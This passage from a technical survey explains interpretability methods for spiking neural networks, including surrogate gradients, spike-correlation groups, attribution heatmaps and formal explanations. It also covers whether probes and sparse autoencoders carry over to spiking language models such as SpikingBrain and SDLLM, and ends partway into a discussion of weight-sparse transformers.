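The usual building block is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. In the version used by Terres-Escudero, Del Ser and colleagues (2024), in *Forward-Forward Learning achieves Highly Selective Latent Representations for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, the neuron's state is a single number $u_t$, the membrane potential. At each step the potential shrinks by a leak factor $a$ and then gains the new input $I_t$:

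$$u_t = a\,u_{t-1} + I_t, \qquad s_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } u_t > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If the potential exceeds the threshold $\theta$, the neuron emits a spike ($s_t = 1$) and the potential resets to zero. The table shows four steps of one neuron with $a = 0.5$ and $\theta = 1$, and lists each potential before any reset.

| Input at every step | Potential at steps 1 to 4 | Spikes |
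|---|---|---|
| 0.53 | 0.53, 0.80, 0.93, 0.99 | None |
| 0.55 | 0.55, 0.83, 0.96, 1.03 | Step 4 |
| 0.60 | 0.60, 0.90, 1.05, 0.60 | Step 3 |
| 0.70 | 0.70, 1.05, 0.70, 1.05 | Steps 2 and 4 |

With an input of 0.50 or less, this neuron would never fire, however long it ran, because its potential can't exceed twice the input.

The neuron's output does not change smoothly with its input. Raising the input from 0.53 to 0.55 adds a spike, while raising it from 0.60 to 0.65 changes nothing. Inputs of 0.55 and 0.60 produce the same number of spikes but at different times, so they can't be told apart by spike count alone.

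Whether that matters depends on how the rest of the network uses the spikes. *Time to Spike?* (2025) distinguishes networks whose output is a spike count or rate from those whose output is the time of the first spike. *Beyond Rate Coding* (2025) shows that a network can learn to use information carried by spike timing. It gave a small spiking network inputs from ten neurons that fired in pairs, where only the gap between the two spikes differed from class to class. The network learned to classify these inputs. As more of the spikes were replaced with spikes at random times, accuracy fell towards the level achievable from spike counts alone. A probe trained on average firing rates would miss this kind of information.

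### Surrogate gradients

The output of a spiking neuron is a step function of its potential, so its derivative is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it does not exist. Ordinary training would therefore have no gradient to follow. The standard solution is a surrogate gradient: the network emits real spikes when it runs, but training uses the derivative of a smooth function instead. *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Classification From Event-Based Vision Using Convolutional Spiking Neural Networks* (2026) uses

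$$g(x) = \frac{0.3}{1 + (\pi x)^2}, \qquad x = u_t - \theta.$$

For the neuron in the table with input 0.55, this gives 0.10 at step 1 and 0.30 at step 3, when the potential is close to the threshold. The true derivative is zero at both steps.

Replacing the derivative is good enough for training, but interpretability methods need to describe the network that runs. *Adaptive Surrogate Gradients for Sequential Reinforcement Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) mathematically analyzes an ordinary sigmoid network as a stand-in for a spiking one, and finds that the replacement changes the gradient's direction as well as its size. The gradient shortcut for finding circuits could therefore rank components in the wrong order. Derivatives also miss the effect of switching experts in MoE models, but the problem is worse in spiking networks because every neuron acts as a switch.

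### Finding groups by correlated spikes

*Rare Events, Real Signals* (2026) looks for neurons that fire together instead of using gradients. Its main network is a spiking ResNet-18, a convolutional image classifier with 11.2 million parameters. The network sorts small photographs from the CIFAR-100 dataset into 100 classes with 72.18% accuracy. This figure is slightly inflated because the researchers chose the training checkpoint with the best test accuracy. The network processes each image for four time steps, and the average neuron fires only about 0.072 times per image, or once every 14 images.

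A neuron that fires so rarely carries little information about the class. Its spike count has an entropy of less than 0.4 bits, whereas identifying one of 100 equally common classes takes 6.6 bits, so the information has to come from many neurons together.

The researchers ran all 10,000 test images through the network, which gave each neuron a record of 40,000 steps. They sampled about 8,000 neurons per layer and compared neurons in consecutive layers using the spike time tiling coefficient, a correlation measure designed to depend little on firing rates:

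$$\mathrm{STTC} = \frac{q_{AB} + q_{BA}}{2}, \qquad q_{AB} = \frac{P_A - T_B}{1 - P_A T_B}.$$

Here $P_A$ is the share of neuron A's spikes that coincide with a spike from B, and $T_B$ is the share of steps in which B fires. For $q_{BA}$, the two neurons swap roles. Suppose both neurons fire in 2% of steps, or 800 times each. If they were independent, about 16 spikes would coincide and the score would be about 0. If 80 coincide, the score is (0.10 − 0.02)/(1 − 0.002) = 0.08, which is weak even though the spikes coincide five times as often as chance predicts.

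To judge significance, the researchers shifted the spike records in time by random amounts, 150 times, and kept pairs whose score was more than four standard deviations above the average for the shifted records. A neuron's group is all the neurons in the previous layer that pass this test with it. About 7% to 8% of pairs were significantly correlated in the early and middle layers, and 13.9% between the last two layers. Groups near the output therefore have about a thousand members on average.

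### How a neuron responds to its group

The researchers then plotted each neuron's probability of firing against the number $n$ of group members that fired in the same step. For many neurons, the curve resembled a ReLU, the standard activation function of ordinary networks, which is flat up to a threshold and then rises in a straight line:

$$p(n) \approx \max\big(0,\; b\,(n - n_0)\big).$$

The rise began when roughly 5% to 16% of the group fired together. Only about the largest 8% of joint events reach this size. For a group of 1,000, the neuron would usually stay silent until 50 to 160 members fired at once. The slope $b$ was lower for larger groups, and rescaling $n$ by a power of the group size brought the curves close together.

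The researchers trained several types of classifier to predict a neuron's spikes, first from the number of active group members and then from each member's spike record. Knowing which members fired, rather than only how many, improved the predictions only slightly. If this holds more widely, these networks would be easier to monitor, because one count could replace hundreds of activations. It also differs considerably from the view behind SAEs, in which the particular combination of active neurons determines the concept.

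The large joint events also carry most of the information about the class. For each neuron, the researchers measured the mutual information between its spike count $X$ and the class $Y$,

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y),$$

which is how much knowing the class reduces uncertainty about the count. They defined the neuron's preferred class as the one with the highest mutual information. In the last layer, the most informative fifth of neurons behaved as expected: the more of a neuron's group fired together, the closer the image's class was in meaning to the preferred class. These neurons also tended to have the largest groups.

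However, the ReLU-like curve doesn't describe every neuron. When the researchers checked whether the slopes were stable, they excluded neurons that the curve fitted poorly. This removed 11 neurons in the last layer but 5,946 in the middle one, at least two thirds of the middle layer's sample. The result is therefore well supported for the last layer but much less general for the middle one.

### Noise, attacks and shuffled weights

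The researchers kept the groups fixed and changed the images. In one test, they replaced 90% of each image's signal with random noise. Neurons fired less, large joint events became rarer, and those that remained mostly occurred on images unrelated to the neuron's preferred class. Such heavy noise would disrupt almost any measure of the network, so this test is fairly easy to pass.

The adversarial test is more informative because it changes each image too little for a person to notice. The response curves changed most in the early and middle layers. Neurons with high mutual information kept nearly the same slope, while less informative neurons varied much more. The researchers also trained a logistic regression, in effect a probe, to detect attacked images from joint firing. They computed the attack from surrogate gradients, so a stronger attack on the same network may exist.

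A further control shuffled the trained weights within each layer. The ReLU-like responses disappeared and the deep layers no longer formed coherent groups, but the share of significant correlations in the early and middle layers stayed about the same. Correlated neurons in those layers are therefore poor evidence that training created the group. The loss of the ReLU-like responses is also hard to interpret, because a network that has almost stopped firing would lose them whatever the cause. After the shuffle, fewer than 40% of neurons were still active in one of the two pairs of layers shown, and fewer than 10% in the other.

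### Are the groups causes?

All of this evidence is correlational. Two neurons that both respond to fur will fire together whether or not one affects the other. Selecting group members by their correlation with a neuron also makes it likely that the neuron will fire more when many members do. The researchers compared their groups with uncorrelated groups of the same size, which shows that the selected groups differ from uncorrelated ones but does not remove this circularity.

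Some members of the group can't directly cause the neuron's spikes, because a neuron in a convolutional layer receives input only from a small region of the previous layer. The researchers separated members inside this region from those outside it. In the last pair of layers, neurons outside the region were about as likely to belong to the group as neurons inside it. Silencing the members outside the region would not affect the neuron's spikes.

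The researchers leave causal tests to future work. The obvious experiment is to silence the group members connected to the neuron and measure how much its firing drops, then do the same with equally active neurons from the same region but outside the group. If silencing the group members reduced the neuron's firing much more, the group would have a causal role beyond being a convenient summary.

De Laet, Behzadi-Khormouji and colleagues (2025), in *SVEBI*, did run an intervention, though on convolutional filters rather than correlated groups. They averaged each filter's spikes over time and fitted a sparse linear map from these averages to the network's predicted class:

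$$\min_W \lVert X^{\top} W - L^{\top} \rVert_F^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert w_c \rVert_1 \le \mu \ \text{ for every class } c.$$

The columns of $X$ hold the filter averages for each image, $L$ holds the predictions, and a small $\mu$ forces the fit to use few filters. The method is similar to the k-sparse probes used on MoE experts. De Laet and colleagues then set the selected filters to zero and measured accuracy on the corresponding class.

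The tests used a small network that classifies handwritten digits (98.79% accuracy) and a spiking version of VGG19 that classifies 50 kinds of animal (89.83%). In both, removing the selected filters reduced accuracy more than removing the same number of random filters, for every $\mu$ from 1 to 50. This is evidence that a probe fitted to spikes can find components that the network uses.

The comparison would be stronger if the random filters came from the same layers as the selected ones. In the animal classifier, 318 of the 392 selected filters were in the last convolutional layer, which contains only about 9% of all filters, and the paper describes matching the random filters only by number. The spiking VGG19 also started from the weights of an ordinary VGG19, so the method might work less well on networks trained with spikes from the beginning. Averaging over time removes any information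 in the timing of spikes, as De Laet and colleagues acknowledge. The neuron in the first table would have the same average, 0.25, for both 0.55 and 0.60.

### Heatmaps

Much of the other work asks which parts of an image led to a prediction. An early method, the spike activation map, comes from Kim and Panda (2021), in *Visual explanations from spiking neural networks using inter-spike intervals*. It gives a neuron that fires at step $t$ a score based on how recently it fired before:

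$$N_t = \sum_{t' < t} e^{-\gamma\,(t - t')},$$

where the sum covers its earlier spikes. With $\gamma = 0.5$, spikes one and two steps earlier give a score of 0.97, while spikes 10 and 20 steps earlier give 0.007. Adding the scores across channels at each position produces a heatmap.

Spike activation maps don't need gradients. Kim and Panda also adapted Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method, and found that its heatmaps became blurred in shallow layers as errors from the surrogate gradient accumulated. But a spike activation map shows where the network is active without reference to any class, so it can't separate evidence for the predicted class from evidence against it. Kim and Panda also judged the maps mainly by their similarity to Grad-CAM heatmaps from an ordinary network, which might rely on different parts of the image.

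*Gradient-based feature-attribution explainability methods for spiking neural networks* (Bitar, Rosales and Paulitsch, 2023) kept the surrogates and adapted integrated gradients, which gradually changes a blank image into the real one and sums the gradients along the way. On an ordinary network, all the pixel scores should add up to the total change in the output.

Scores computed with surrogates don't match the change in the model's output. *Softmax-Free Attention in Spiking Transformers as Zero-Temperature Two-Level Systems* (Sotero, Taghipour and Sanchez-Bornot, 2026) measured the error in small spiking transformers whose attention, like their neurons, is all-or-nothing. The scores missed the output change by a median of 24%. When the method was applied to the attention maps, the error was about 0.01% in a version without spiking neurons and 6.5% with them, so the spiking neurons caused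 nearly all of the attention-map error.

Their alternative, thermal integration, temporarily makes the spikes random. A unit whose potential is $h$ above its threshold fires with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta h + c)}}.$$

At $\beta = 0$ the unit fires at its usual rate, set by $c$, regardless of its input. As $\beta$ grows, the unit's behavior approaches the normal all-or-nothing rule. With $c = 0$ and $h = 0.05$, the value when the example neuron with input 0.60 fires, the firing probability is 0.50 at $\beta = 0$, 0.62 at $\beta = 10$ and 0.99 at $\beta = 100$. The method divides the image into 64 patches and starts with the units in every patch firing randomly. It then restores them in stages, one patch at a time, and attributes each change in the output to the patch just restored.

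Sotero and colleagues compared ten methods on six tests. Each test deletes or inserts the highest-scoring patches first, using black, blurred or grey patches as the replacement. The table shows four of the methods, with rank 1 being the best. Shapley sampling removes patches in many random orders and averages the effects.

| Method | Median error in the total | Mean rank | Worst rank |
|---|---|---|---|
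| Integrated gradients on pixels | 24% | 6.61 | 8.0 |
| Removing one patch at a time (grey) | Not applicable | 5.72 | 8.7 |
| Shapley sampling (blurred) | 0 | 3.28 | 6.7 |
| Thermal integration | 0 | 3.33 | 4.0 |

Thermal integration is the most consistent, mainly because Shapley sampling does best when the test removes patches in the same way it does. The zero error doesn't show that the credit is divided well, because any method that restores patches in sequence and records each change will produce scores with the right total. The scores are also noisy, with a correlation of only 0.63 between maps from two halves of the random samples. Each image takes 13,328 runs of the network. The models had two transformer blocks and 64.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, an easier dataset with ten classes.

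The procedure is closely related to activation patching because it corrupts internal units, restores them and measures the output. But it restores everything associated with an image patch at once, so it doesn't identify which neurons or layers matter. Restoring one layer or group at a time would be a natural extension.

### Explanations that a solver can prove

Because spikes are all-or-nothing, a formal solver can reason about them exactly. In *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models*, Kar, Lorini and Masquelier (2026) trained networks whose weights are also restricted, either to 0 and 1 or to −1, 0 and 1. They wrote a logical formula for whether each neuron fires at each step. A solver can then find an abductive explanation, which is a set of input pixels whose values guarantee the network's output whatever the other pixels' values at that step. The set is minimal, so dropping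 any one pixel would lose the guarantee.

The algorithm starts with all 784 pixels and tries dropping them one at a time, keeping a pixel only if the output might change without it. Suppose a neuron fires when at least two of three connected pixels are on, and all three are on. Dropping the first pixel leaves the second and third as the explanation, while starting with the third leaves the first and second. Both explanations are correct, so a minimal explanation isn't necessarily unique, and it may not be the shortest one.

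Kar and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 8 to 128 neurons on handwritten digits. For networks that distinguish three digits, finding an explanation took 6 to 11 hours with a pure logic solver and 192 to 491 seconds with one that also handles integer arithmetic. For all ten digits, the faster solver took 15 minutes to an hour. Explanations contained 98 to 214 pixels on average for three digits and 280 to 437 for ten. An explanation that covers more than half of the image is hard for a person to use, even if every pixel in it is proven necessary.

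The proofs are more useful for checking other methods. Kar and colleagues applied SHAP, a popular tool that estimates importance by sampling inputs, to the same kind of network. On average, 47% of the pixels it marked as relevant had no working connection to the hidden layer, so they could not have affected the output. The figure fell to 37% with a million samples, and it depends on the score threshold for relevance. Heatmap methods could make similar errors on larger spiking networks, where nobody can check for them in this way.

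### Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering

Searches in late 2026 found no study that trained an SAE on a spiking network, steered a spiking network with a vector or used activation patching to trace a circuit in one, though such work may exist under other names. The closest SAE result was *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025), which put an SAE inside an ordinary, non-spiking transformer. That transformer was trained on calcium fluorescence traces from the visual cortex, which measure neural activity indirectly.

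There is some reason to think probes and SAEs would work on spiking image classifiers. *Uncovering the Representation of Spiking Neural Networks Trained with Surrogate Gradient* (2023) compared spiking and ordinary image classifiers layer by layer, checking whether the two networks treat the same pairs of images as similar. The networks' representations were generally fairly similar. The study joined the spikes from all time steps into one long vector, which keeps the timing, and a probe or SAE could use the same vector. When the network runs in software, a probe or SAE could also read the membrane potentials, which are real numbers. Reading them from a neuromorphic chip may be harder.

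At least one other analysis method from dense models has led to a useful change in a spiking model. In *Unveiling the Spatial-temporal Effective Receptive Fields of Spiking Neural Networks*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used gradients to measure how far an input can be from an output and still affect it. They found that a spiking transformer depended on a much narrower region than an ordinary vision transformer, and they attribute this to the spiking model's additional convolutions. Replacing some of these convolutions improved object detection and segmentation. Because the gradients were surrogates, the better performance is stronger evidence for the diagnosis than the measured regions are.

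Steering looks harder. The simplest version would add a constant to a neuron's input, but for the neuron in the first table, adding 0.05 to an input of 0.60 has no effect, and adding 0.10 doubles the number of spikes. Over thousands of neurons with different potentials, these jumps might average out into a gradual change in behaviour. Patching a single step is also harder, because if a researcher inserts a spike without resetting the neuron's potential, the neuron is left in a state that could not occur normally and may fire again too soon. The researcher would have to copy the potential along with the spike, or replace the neuron's output for all four steps.

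## SpikingBrain, a language model converted to spikes

Steering or patching single spikes is difficult, but some of the largest spiking language models avoid the problem. Their developers start from an ordinary transformer and use spikes only to encode its activations. *SpikingBrain* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes two models made this way from Qwen2.5-7B, a dense open-weight model.

Half of the layers in SpikingBrain-7B use linear attention, and the other half use sliding-window attention, in which each token attends only to roughly the last 4,000 tokens. SpikingBrain-76B combines linear attention with another kind of attention in every layer. In 21 of its 28 layers, it also has experts, which the researchers made by copying the dense model's feed-forward networks. Each token uses a shared expert and one of 16 routed experts. After these changes, the researchers trained the models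 on at least 150 billion tokens, about 2% of what training from scratch usually takes.

In *SpikingBrain2.0*, Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) converted Qwen3-4B-Instruct into a model with 5 billion parameters, using only 14 billion tokens. Of its 36 layers, 26 use a form of linear attention, nine attend to selected blocks of text, and the last keeps full attention. In the first stage of training, they trained the model to match the source model's attention output at every layer and its final predictions.

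### How an activation becomes spikes

SpikingBrain encodes the input to each multiplication by a weight matrix. The first step computes a threshold $V$ from the average size of the activations $x$ and rounds each activation to a whole number of thresholds:

$$V = \frac{1}{k}\,\mathrm{mean}(|x|), \qquad s = \mathrm{round}(x / V).$$

The researchers use $k = 3$. Suppose the activations are 0.62, −0.33, 0.21 and 0.04. Their average size is 0.30, so the threshold is 0.10, and the counts are 6, −3, 2 and 0.

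The second step spreads each count over time. The simplest code uses one spike per unit of the count, so a count of 6 takes six spikes. A more compact code represents the count in binary, with one digit per time step, and uses negative spikes for negative numbers.

| Activation | Count | Step 1 (worth 1) | Step 2 (worth 2) | Step 3 (worth 4) | Value recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
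| −0.33 | −3 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −0.30 |
| 0.21 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

At each step, the hardware adds up the weights of the inputs that spiked. It then combines the steps according to their worth:

$$y = V \sum_t 2^{t-1}\, W s_t = V\, W s.$$

The two sides are equal because matrix multiplication is linear. A GPU can therefore skip the second step and multiply the weights by the integer counts. When run this way, SpikingBrain is a quantized network, meaning it represents numbers at reduced precision.

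SpikingBrain-7B's reported sparsity of 69.15% is the share of time slots without a spike. In the example, 7 of the 12 slots are empty, or 58%. The published figures are not quite consistent, because the reported average of 1.13 spikes per activation would leave 62% of slots empty if every activation had three slots. SpikingBrain 2.0 uses seven steps and reaches 64.31% sparsity.

This sparsity could save energy, but it gives no reason to expect the neurons to be easier to interpret. Most of the empty slots are zeros in the binary form of small numbers. Only 18.4% of activations in SpikingBrain-7B produce no spikes, so more than four fifths are non-zero on a typical token, whereas almost every latent in an SAE is zero.

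### Accuracy beside the source model

The table shows percentage scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. For the first two models, the last column comes from separate evaluations, so its starting scores differ slightly from those in the column before it.

| Model | Source model | Converted, without spikes | Effect of adding spikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpikingBrain-7B | 74.2 | 65.8 | 67.5 to 65.5 |
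| SpikingBrain-76B | 75.3 | 73.6 | 72.5 to 70.8 |
| SpikingBrain 2.0 | 68.3 | 62.4 | 62.4 to 62.2 |

Using spikes lowers scores by at most about two points, including the effect of rounding the weights to 8 bits. Changing the attention mechanism lowers them much more in the two smaller models. SpikingBrain-76B stays closer to its source model, but it uses 12 billion parameters per token, compared with the source's 7 billion.

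A controlled experiment on the smaller Qwen3-1.7B supports this. Pan and colleagues trained one version with spike coding, one with hybrid attention, and one with both, each on 5 billion tokens. The original model scored 61.8 on MMLU. The score fell to 61.2 with spike coding alone, 56.1 with hybrid attention alone, and 54.9 with both.

Instruction following dropped more than knowledge did. On IFEval, the fine-tuned SpikingBrain-7B scored 42.7 and Qwen2.5-7B scored 73.2. SpikingBrain 2.0 scored 68.8, closer to its source model's 81.0. Differences in fine-tuning data probably explain part of both gaps, since the researchers used only open datasets.

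### SDLLM, which keeps the original attention

*Spike-driven Large Language Model* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a second design, SDLLM, that keeps the transformer's attention. The main version needs no further training. It rounds the weights to 4 bits and the activations to counts between about −8 and 7, then sends each count as up to eight positive or negative spikes.

With so few levels, one very large activation would make the scale coarser for all the others. SDLLM therefore multiplies the activations by a fixed rotation before rounding, which spreads large values over many entries. For example, such a rotation can turn (4, 0, 0, 0) into (2, 2, 2, 2). Allowing negative spike counts cut the average number of spikes per activation from 7.52 to 1.78 in one part of LLaMA2-7B.

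The table shows results for LLaMA3-8B. The first score column is the average over six sets of fairly easy questions, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems.

| Version | Easy questions (%) | GSM8K (%) | Estimated energy (joules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.2 | 48.6 | 36.7 |
| SDLLM, 4-bit weights, 8 steps | 66.7 | 18.8 | 0.75 |
| SDLLM, 6-bit weights, 32 steps | 74.0 | 46.6 | 4.58 |

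The lowest-energy version loses about a tenth of its score on easy questions but more than 60% on mathematics. The finer version recovers nearly all of the lost score but uses about six times as much energy. An average over easy questions can hide large losses on harder ones, so anyone who reuses a probe on such a model should also test it on difficult inputs.

### Using the usual methods on a GPU

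Spike coding changes only the inputs to the matrix multiplications, and each layer still adds a real-valued output to the residual stream. A researcher with a GPU can record that stream, train a probe or an SAE on it, or add a steering vector, just as with a dense model. The 76B model has a router, and the linear-attention layers have a recurrent state, so the complications from MoE and recurrent models also apply.

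One can also read the counts directly. In SDLLM, a linear probe would need the same rotation as the activations, and would then give the same score apart from rounding error. Methods that look for a concept in a single neuron would be harder to apply, because the rotation spreads each neuron's activation across many counts.

The rounding error is small at any one point in SpikingBrain. Rounding to multiples of $V$ adds an error with a variance of roughly $V^2/12$. Pan and colleagues note that the average size of an activation is typically about 0.8 standard deviations. This makes $V$ about 0.27 standard deviations and the error's variance about 0.6% of the activation's variance. The SAEs for MoE models left between 1% and 25% of the variance unexplained, so an SAE's own error would usually be larger. But errors from many layers add up, and even a small error can change which expert the 76B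 model selects or which block of text SpikingBrain 2.0 attends to.

Rounding can also erase a small steering change. For example, adding 0.03 to the activation of 0.21 leaves its spike count at 2. As with spiking neurons, these rounding errors should roughly average out over thousands of activations.

A strong push can also change activations the researcher didn't target, because they share a threshold. If a researcher adds 1.2 to the first activation in the example, the average size doubles to 0.60 and the threshold doubles to 0.20. The second activation is still −0.33, but the model rounds it to −0.40 instead of −0.30. SpikingBrain 2.0 sets a separate scale for each group of 128 activations, which confines this effect to the group.

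Rounding, like spiking, needs a substitute gradient, so during training the gradient is computed as if rounding left the value unchanged. Circuit discovery could do the same. Its estimates should be better than in the spiking image classifiers, because a count with many levels is much closer to smooth than an all-or-nothing spike, but this still needs testing.

### When timing carries information

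SpikingBrain's spikes carry no information beyond the counts they encode. With the simplest code, shuffling a neuron's spikes in time doesn't change the result. Timing matters with the binary code, but only because each time step stands for a fixed amount.

When a neuron leaks, the order of its inputs can affect whether it fires. SpikingBrain's neurons don't leak, but *BiSpikCLM* (2026) presents a language model built from leaky neurons like those in the image classifiers. Suppose a neuron keeps half of its potential from one step to the next and fires when it reaches 1. Inputs of 0.8 and then 0.5 bring it to 0.9, so it does not fire. The same inputs in the opposite order bring it to 1.05, and it fires. Both sequences total 1.3, so a probe that reads only totals could not distinguish them.

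The time of a neuron's first spike can carry information, and so can the order in which several neurons fire, as *Rethinking the Tradeoff Between Temporal Encoding and Nonlinear Computation* (2026) explains. A model trained with spikes from the start, such as the one in *NeuronSpark* (2026), has more opportunity to learn these timing codes than one that inherits its representations from a transformer.

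But training a spiking model from scratch does not guarantee that timing matters. The model in *Winner-Take-All Spiking Transformer for Language Modeling* (2026) trains on integers by default and uses spikes only when it runs. Shuffling the spikes within each token, while keeping the counts the same, is a simple way to test whether timing matters in any of these models. If the predictions get worse, a probe should read the spikes at each step and not just their sum.

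### Reading a model on a neuromorphic chip

The energy savings reported for SpikingBrain so far come from an estimate and a simulation, not from running the model on a neuromorphic chip. For the first version, Pan and colleagues estimated that spikes would use 85.2% less energy per operation than ordinary 8-bit arithmetic, but this leaves out the energy needed to route spikes and assumes that the chip can skip the weights of every silent input. For version 2.0, they simulated a circuit design for the matrix multiplications, which used 46.5% to 48.1% less power than an 8-bit design. The two figures are for different hardware, but the smaller saving is more credible because the simulation includes more of the circuit.

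On a chip that sends spikes step by step, the count may never exist as a single number. A monitor would have to collect the spikes from every step and add them up with the right weights. If it stopped after the first step in the example, it would read 0, −1, 0 and 0 instead of 6, −3, 2 and 0. A probe trained on the same counts on a GPU should work unchanged on the monitor's complete counts, as long as the chip does the same arithmetic.

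Intel's Loihi 2 might make this easier. According to Xu and colleagues, its users can program how a neuron updates its state and when it fires, and its spikes can carry a size or a sign. A single message could then contain the whole count. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work that ran a language model with 16-bit activations on several Loihi 2 chips. They do not say which internal states an operator can read while the chip is running, or how much reading them would slow the chip. Those details depend on Intel's hardware and software and would determine whether continuous monitoring is practical.

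Computing the probe on the chip may be more efficient. A linear probe is one more row of weights, so the chip could evaluate it like any other neuron and export one number per token. At the average of 1.13 spikes per activation, a probe on a vector of 2,048 activations, the width of Qwen3-1.7B, would need about 2,300 additions per token. An SAE with 32,768 latents would need about 76 million, plus memory for its weights. These figures leave out data movement, which could use more resources than the additions.

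### How to test whether probes and SAEs survive conversion

Preprint searches in late 2026 for interpretability studies of spiking language models found only architecture papers, such as *Adaptive Spiking Neurons for Vision and Language Modeling* (2026), though such studies may exist elsewhere. The most direct study would apply the source model's probes, SAEs and steering vectors to the converted model without retraining them, and measure how much worse they work.

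Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, provides a template. He rounded the weights of the dense Gemma-2-2B to different precisions, then ran the same unchanged SAE on the original and rounded models, using the same text. He counted a latent as surviving if its activations in the two models correlated above 0.9. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text.

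| Precision of weights | Change in perplexity | Latents that survived |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | +2.6% | 99.1% |
| 7 bits | −5.6% | 81.3% |
| 6 bits | +4.0% | 51.3% |
| 4 bits | +46.1% | 12.4% |

At 7 bits, the model predicted text slightly better even though nearly a fifth of the latents failed the test. Good benchmark scores are therefore weak evidence that an old SAE still works. However, the 0.9 threshold is strict, and no latent fell below 0.5 even at 6 bits, so most of the damage from rounding was partial. Latents with low peak activations were the most fragile, which could matter for safety if a rare but dangerous concept has such a latent.

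SpikingBrain's 8-bit weights fall within the safe range in this table. SDLLM's 4-bit weights do not, although SDLLM's rotation may help. However, Duan did not round the activations, whereas both spiking designs do.

Studies of pruning, which sets some weights to zero, are also fairly encouraging. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) found that SAEs trained on the original model did only slightly worse on a pruned model than newly trained ones (*On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*). In *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), removing half the weights in Gemma 3 1B raised the variance that an existing SAE left unexplained from 1.1% to 2.4% with one pruning method and to 7.7% with another. Replacing the attention mechanism is the most demanding part of SpikingBrain's conversion, and neither study did this.

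Qwen3-1.7B would be a good model for the test. *Qwen-Scope* provides SAEs for all its layers, and the SpikingBrain researchers have already worked out how to convert it. Four versions would be enough: the original, one with spikes only, one with hybrid attention only, and one with both. A researcher would run the same text through each and record the SAE's reconstruction error, the correlation of each latent with its original activations, the errors of a probe at its original threshold, and the effect of a steering vector at its original strength.

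The researcher should also train a new probe on each version. If the new probe works and the old one doesn't, the information is still there but the model represents it differently. If both fail, the conversion has probably removed the information, or at least made it much harder to decode.

*SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) describes an SAE for layer 25 of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. SpikingBrain-7B comes from the base version of that model, which has no instruction training, but this mismatch may not matter much. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) tested an SAE trained on the base version of Gemma-2-2B. Replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions raised the loss by 0.863 in the base version and 0.886 in the chat version.

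The source model's probes and SAEs are more likely to work on SpikingBrain 2.0 than on the first version, because version 2.0 was trained to match the source model's attention outputs layer by layer. But the later long-context training and fine-tuning on a million examples had no such constraint, so the test should include checkpoints from before and after those stages.

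## Models trained to be sparse so that they can be read

SpikingBrain is designed to be sparse to save energy. Other models are made sparse so that people can understand them, sometimes with a large loss of efficiency.

### Keeping most weights at zero

In an ordinary transformer, every neuron connects to every entry of the residual stream, which makes it hard to trace what the neuron reads and writes. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) removed most of these connections by training small language models on Python code with most weights held at exactly zero. This discourages a model from spreading one concept over many neurons.

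One method of training sparse models adds a step to ordinary training. After each update, it keeps the largest entries of every weight matrix, ignoring sign, and sets the rest to zero. If the limit is two nonzero weights and an update produces 0.8, −0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the matrix becomes 0.8, −0.5, 0 and 0. A zeroed weight can return if its next update is large enough. Training starts with a dense model, and the limit usually tightens over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

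To find circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. They gave every node in the model a switch. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or one entry that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. With $\bar{x}_i$ as the node's average activation on ordinary code, the switch is

$$x_i \leftarrow \begin{cases} x_i & \text{if } \tau_i > 0 \\ \bar{x}_i & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

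They then trained the numbers $\tau_i$ to keep both the task loss and the number of active nodes low. Like training a spiking network, this needs a surrogate gradient. They looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86% for the correct token.

The sparse model's circuits had about one sixteenth as many edges as those of a dense model that predicted Python equally well. Counting edges somewhat favours sparse models by construction, because an edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes, and a dense model has one between nearly every pair of nodes that can be connected. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the comparison on simple English stories and counted nodes instead. The sparse models still had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, but on the third only some of them did, and the difference was smaller.

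### Two circuits

One circuit that Gao and colleagues describe in full decides whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first feed-forward layer, one neuron is positive on either kind of opening quote, so it detects quotes. A second neuron is positive on a double quote and negative on a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to decide where to look and the second to decide what to copy. Its output at the last token is

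$$o = \frac{\sum_j e^{\,q k_j}\, v_j}{\sum_j e^{\,q k_j}},$$

where $k_j$ comes from the detector, $v_j$ comes from the neuron for the type of quote, and $q$ is roughly constant. As a made-up example, suppose $q k_j$ is 5 at the opening quote and 0 at the 19 other tokens, while $v_j$ is +1 for a double quote, −1 for a single quote and 0 elsewhere. The opening quote receives 89% of the attention, so the output is +0.89 or −0.89, and its sign determines the closing mark.

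Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and compares the result with a threshold. Two open brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100, so a long nested list should make the model write one closing bracket where two are needed. The full model does make this mistake, and so do dense models of similar ability. This is the best evidence in the paper that a circuit from a sparse model can reveal something about a dense one. The same kind of dilution made averaging probes miss attacks in long prompts.

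These are favourable examples, because the researchers chose three tasks whose circuits looked simple and spent about a day on each. Some nodes in the quotation circuit also respond to other things in ordinary code.

### Small circuits can be misleading

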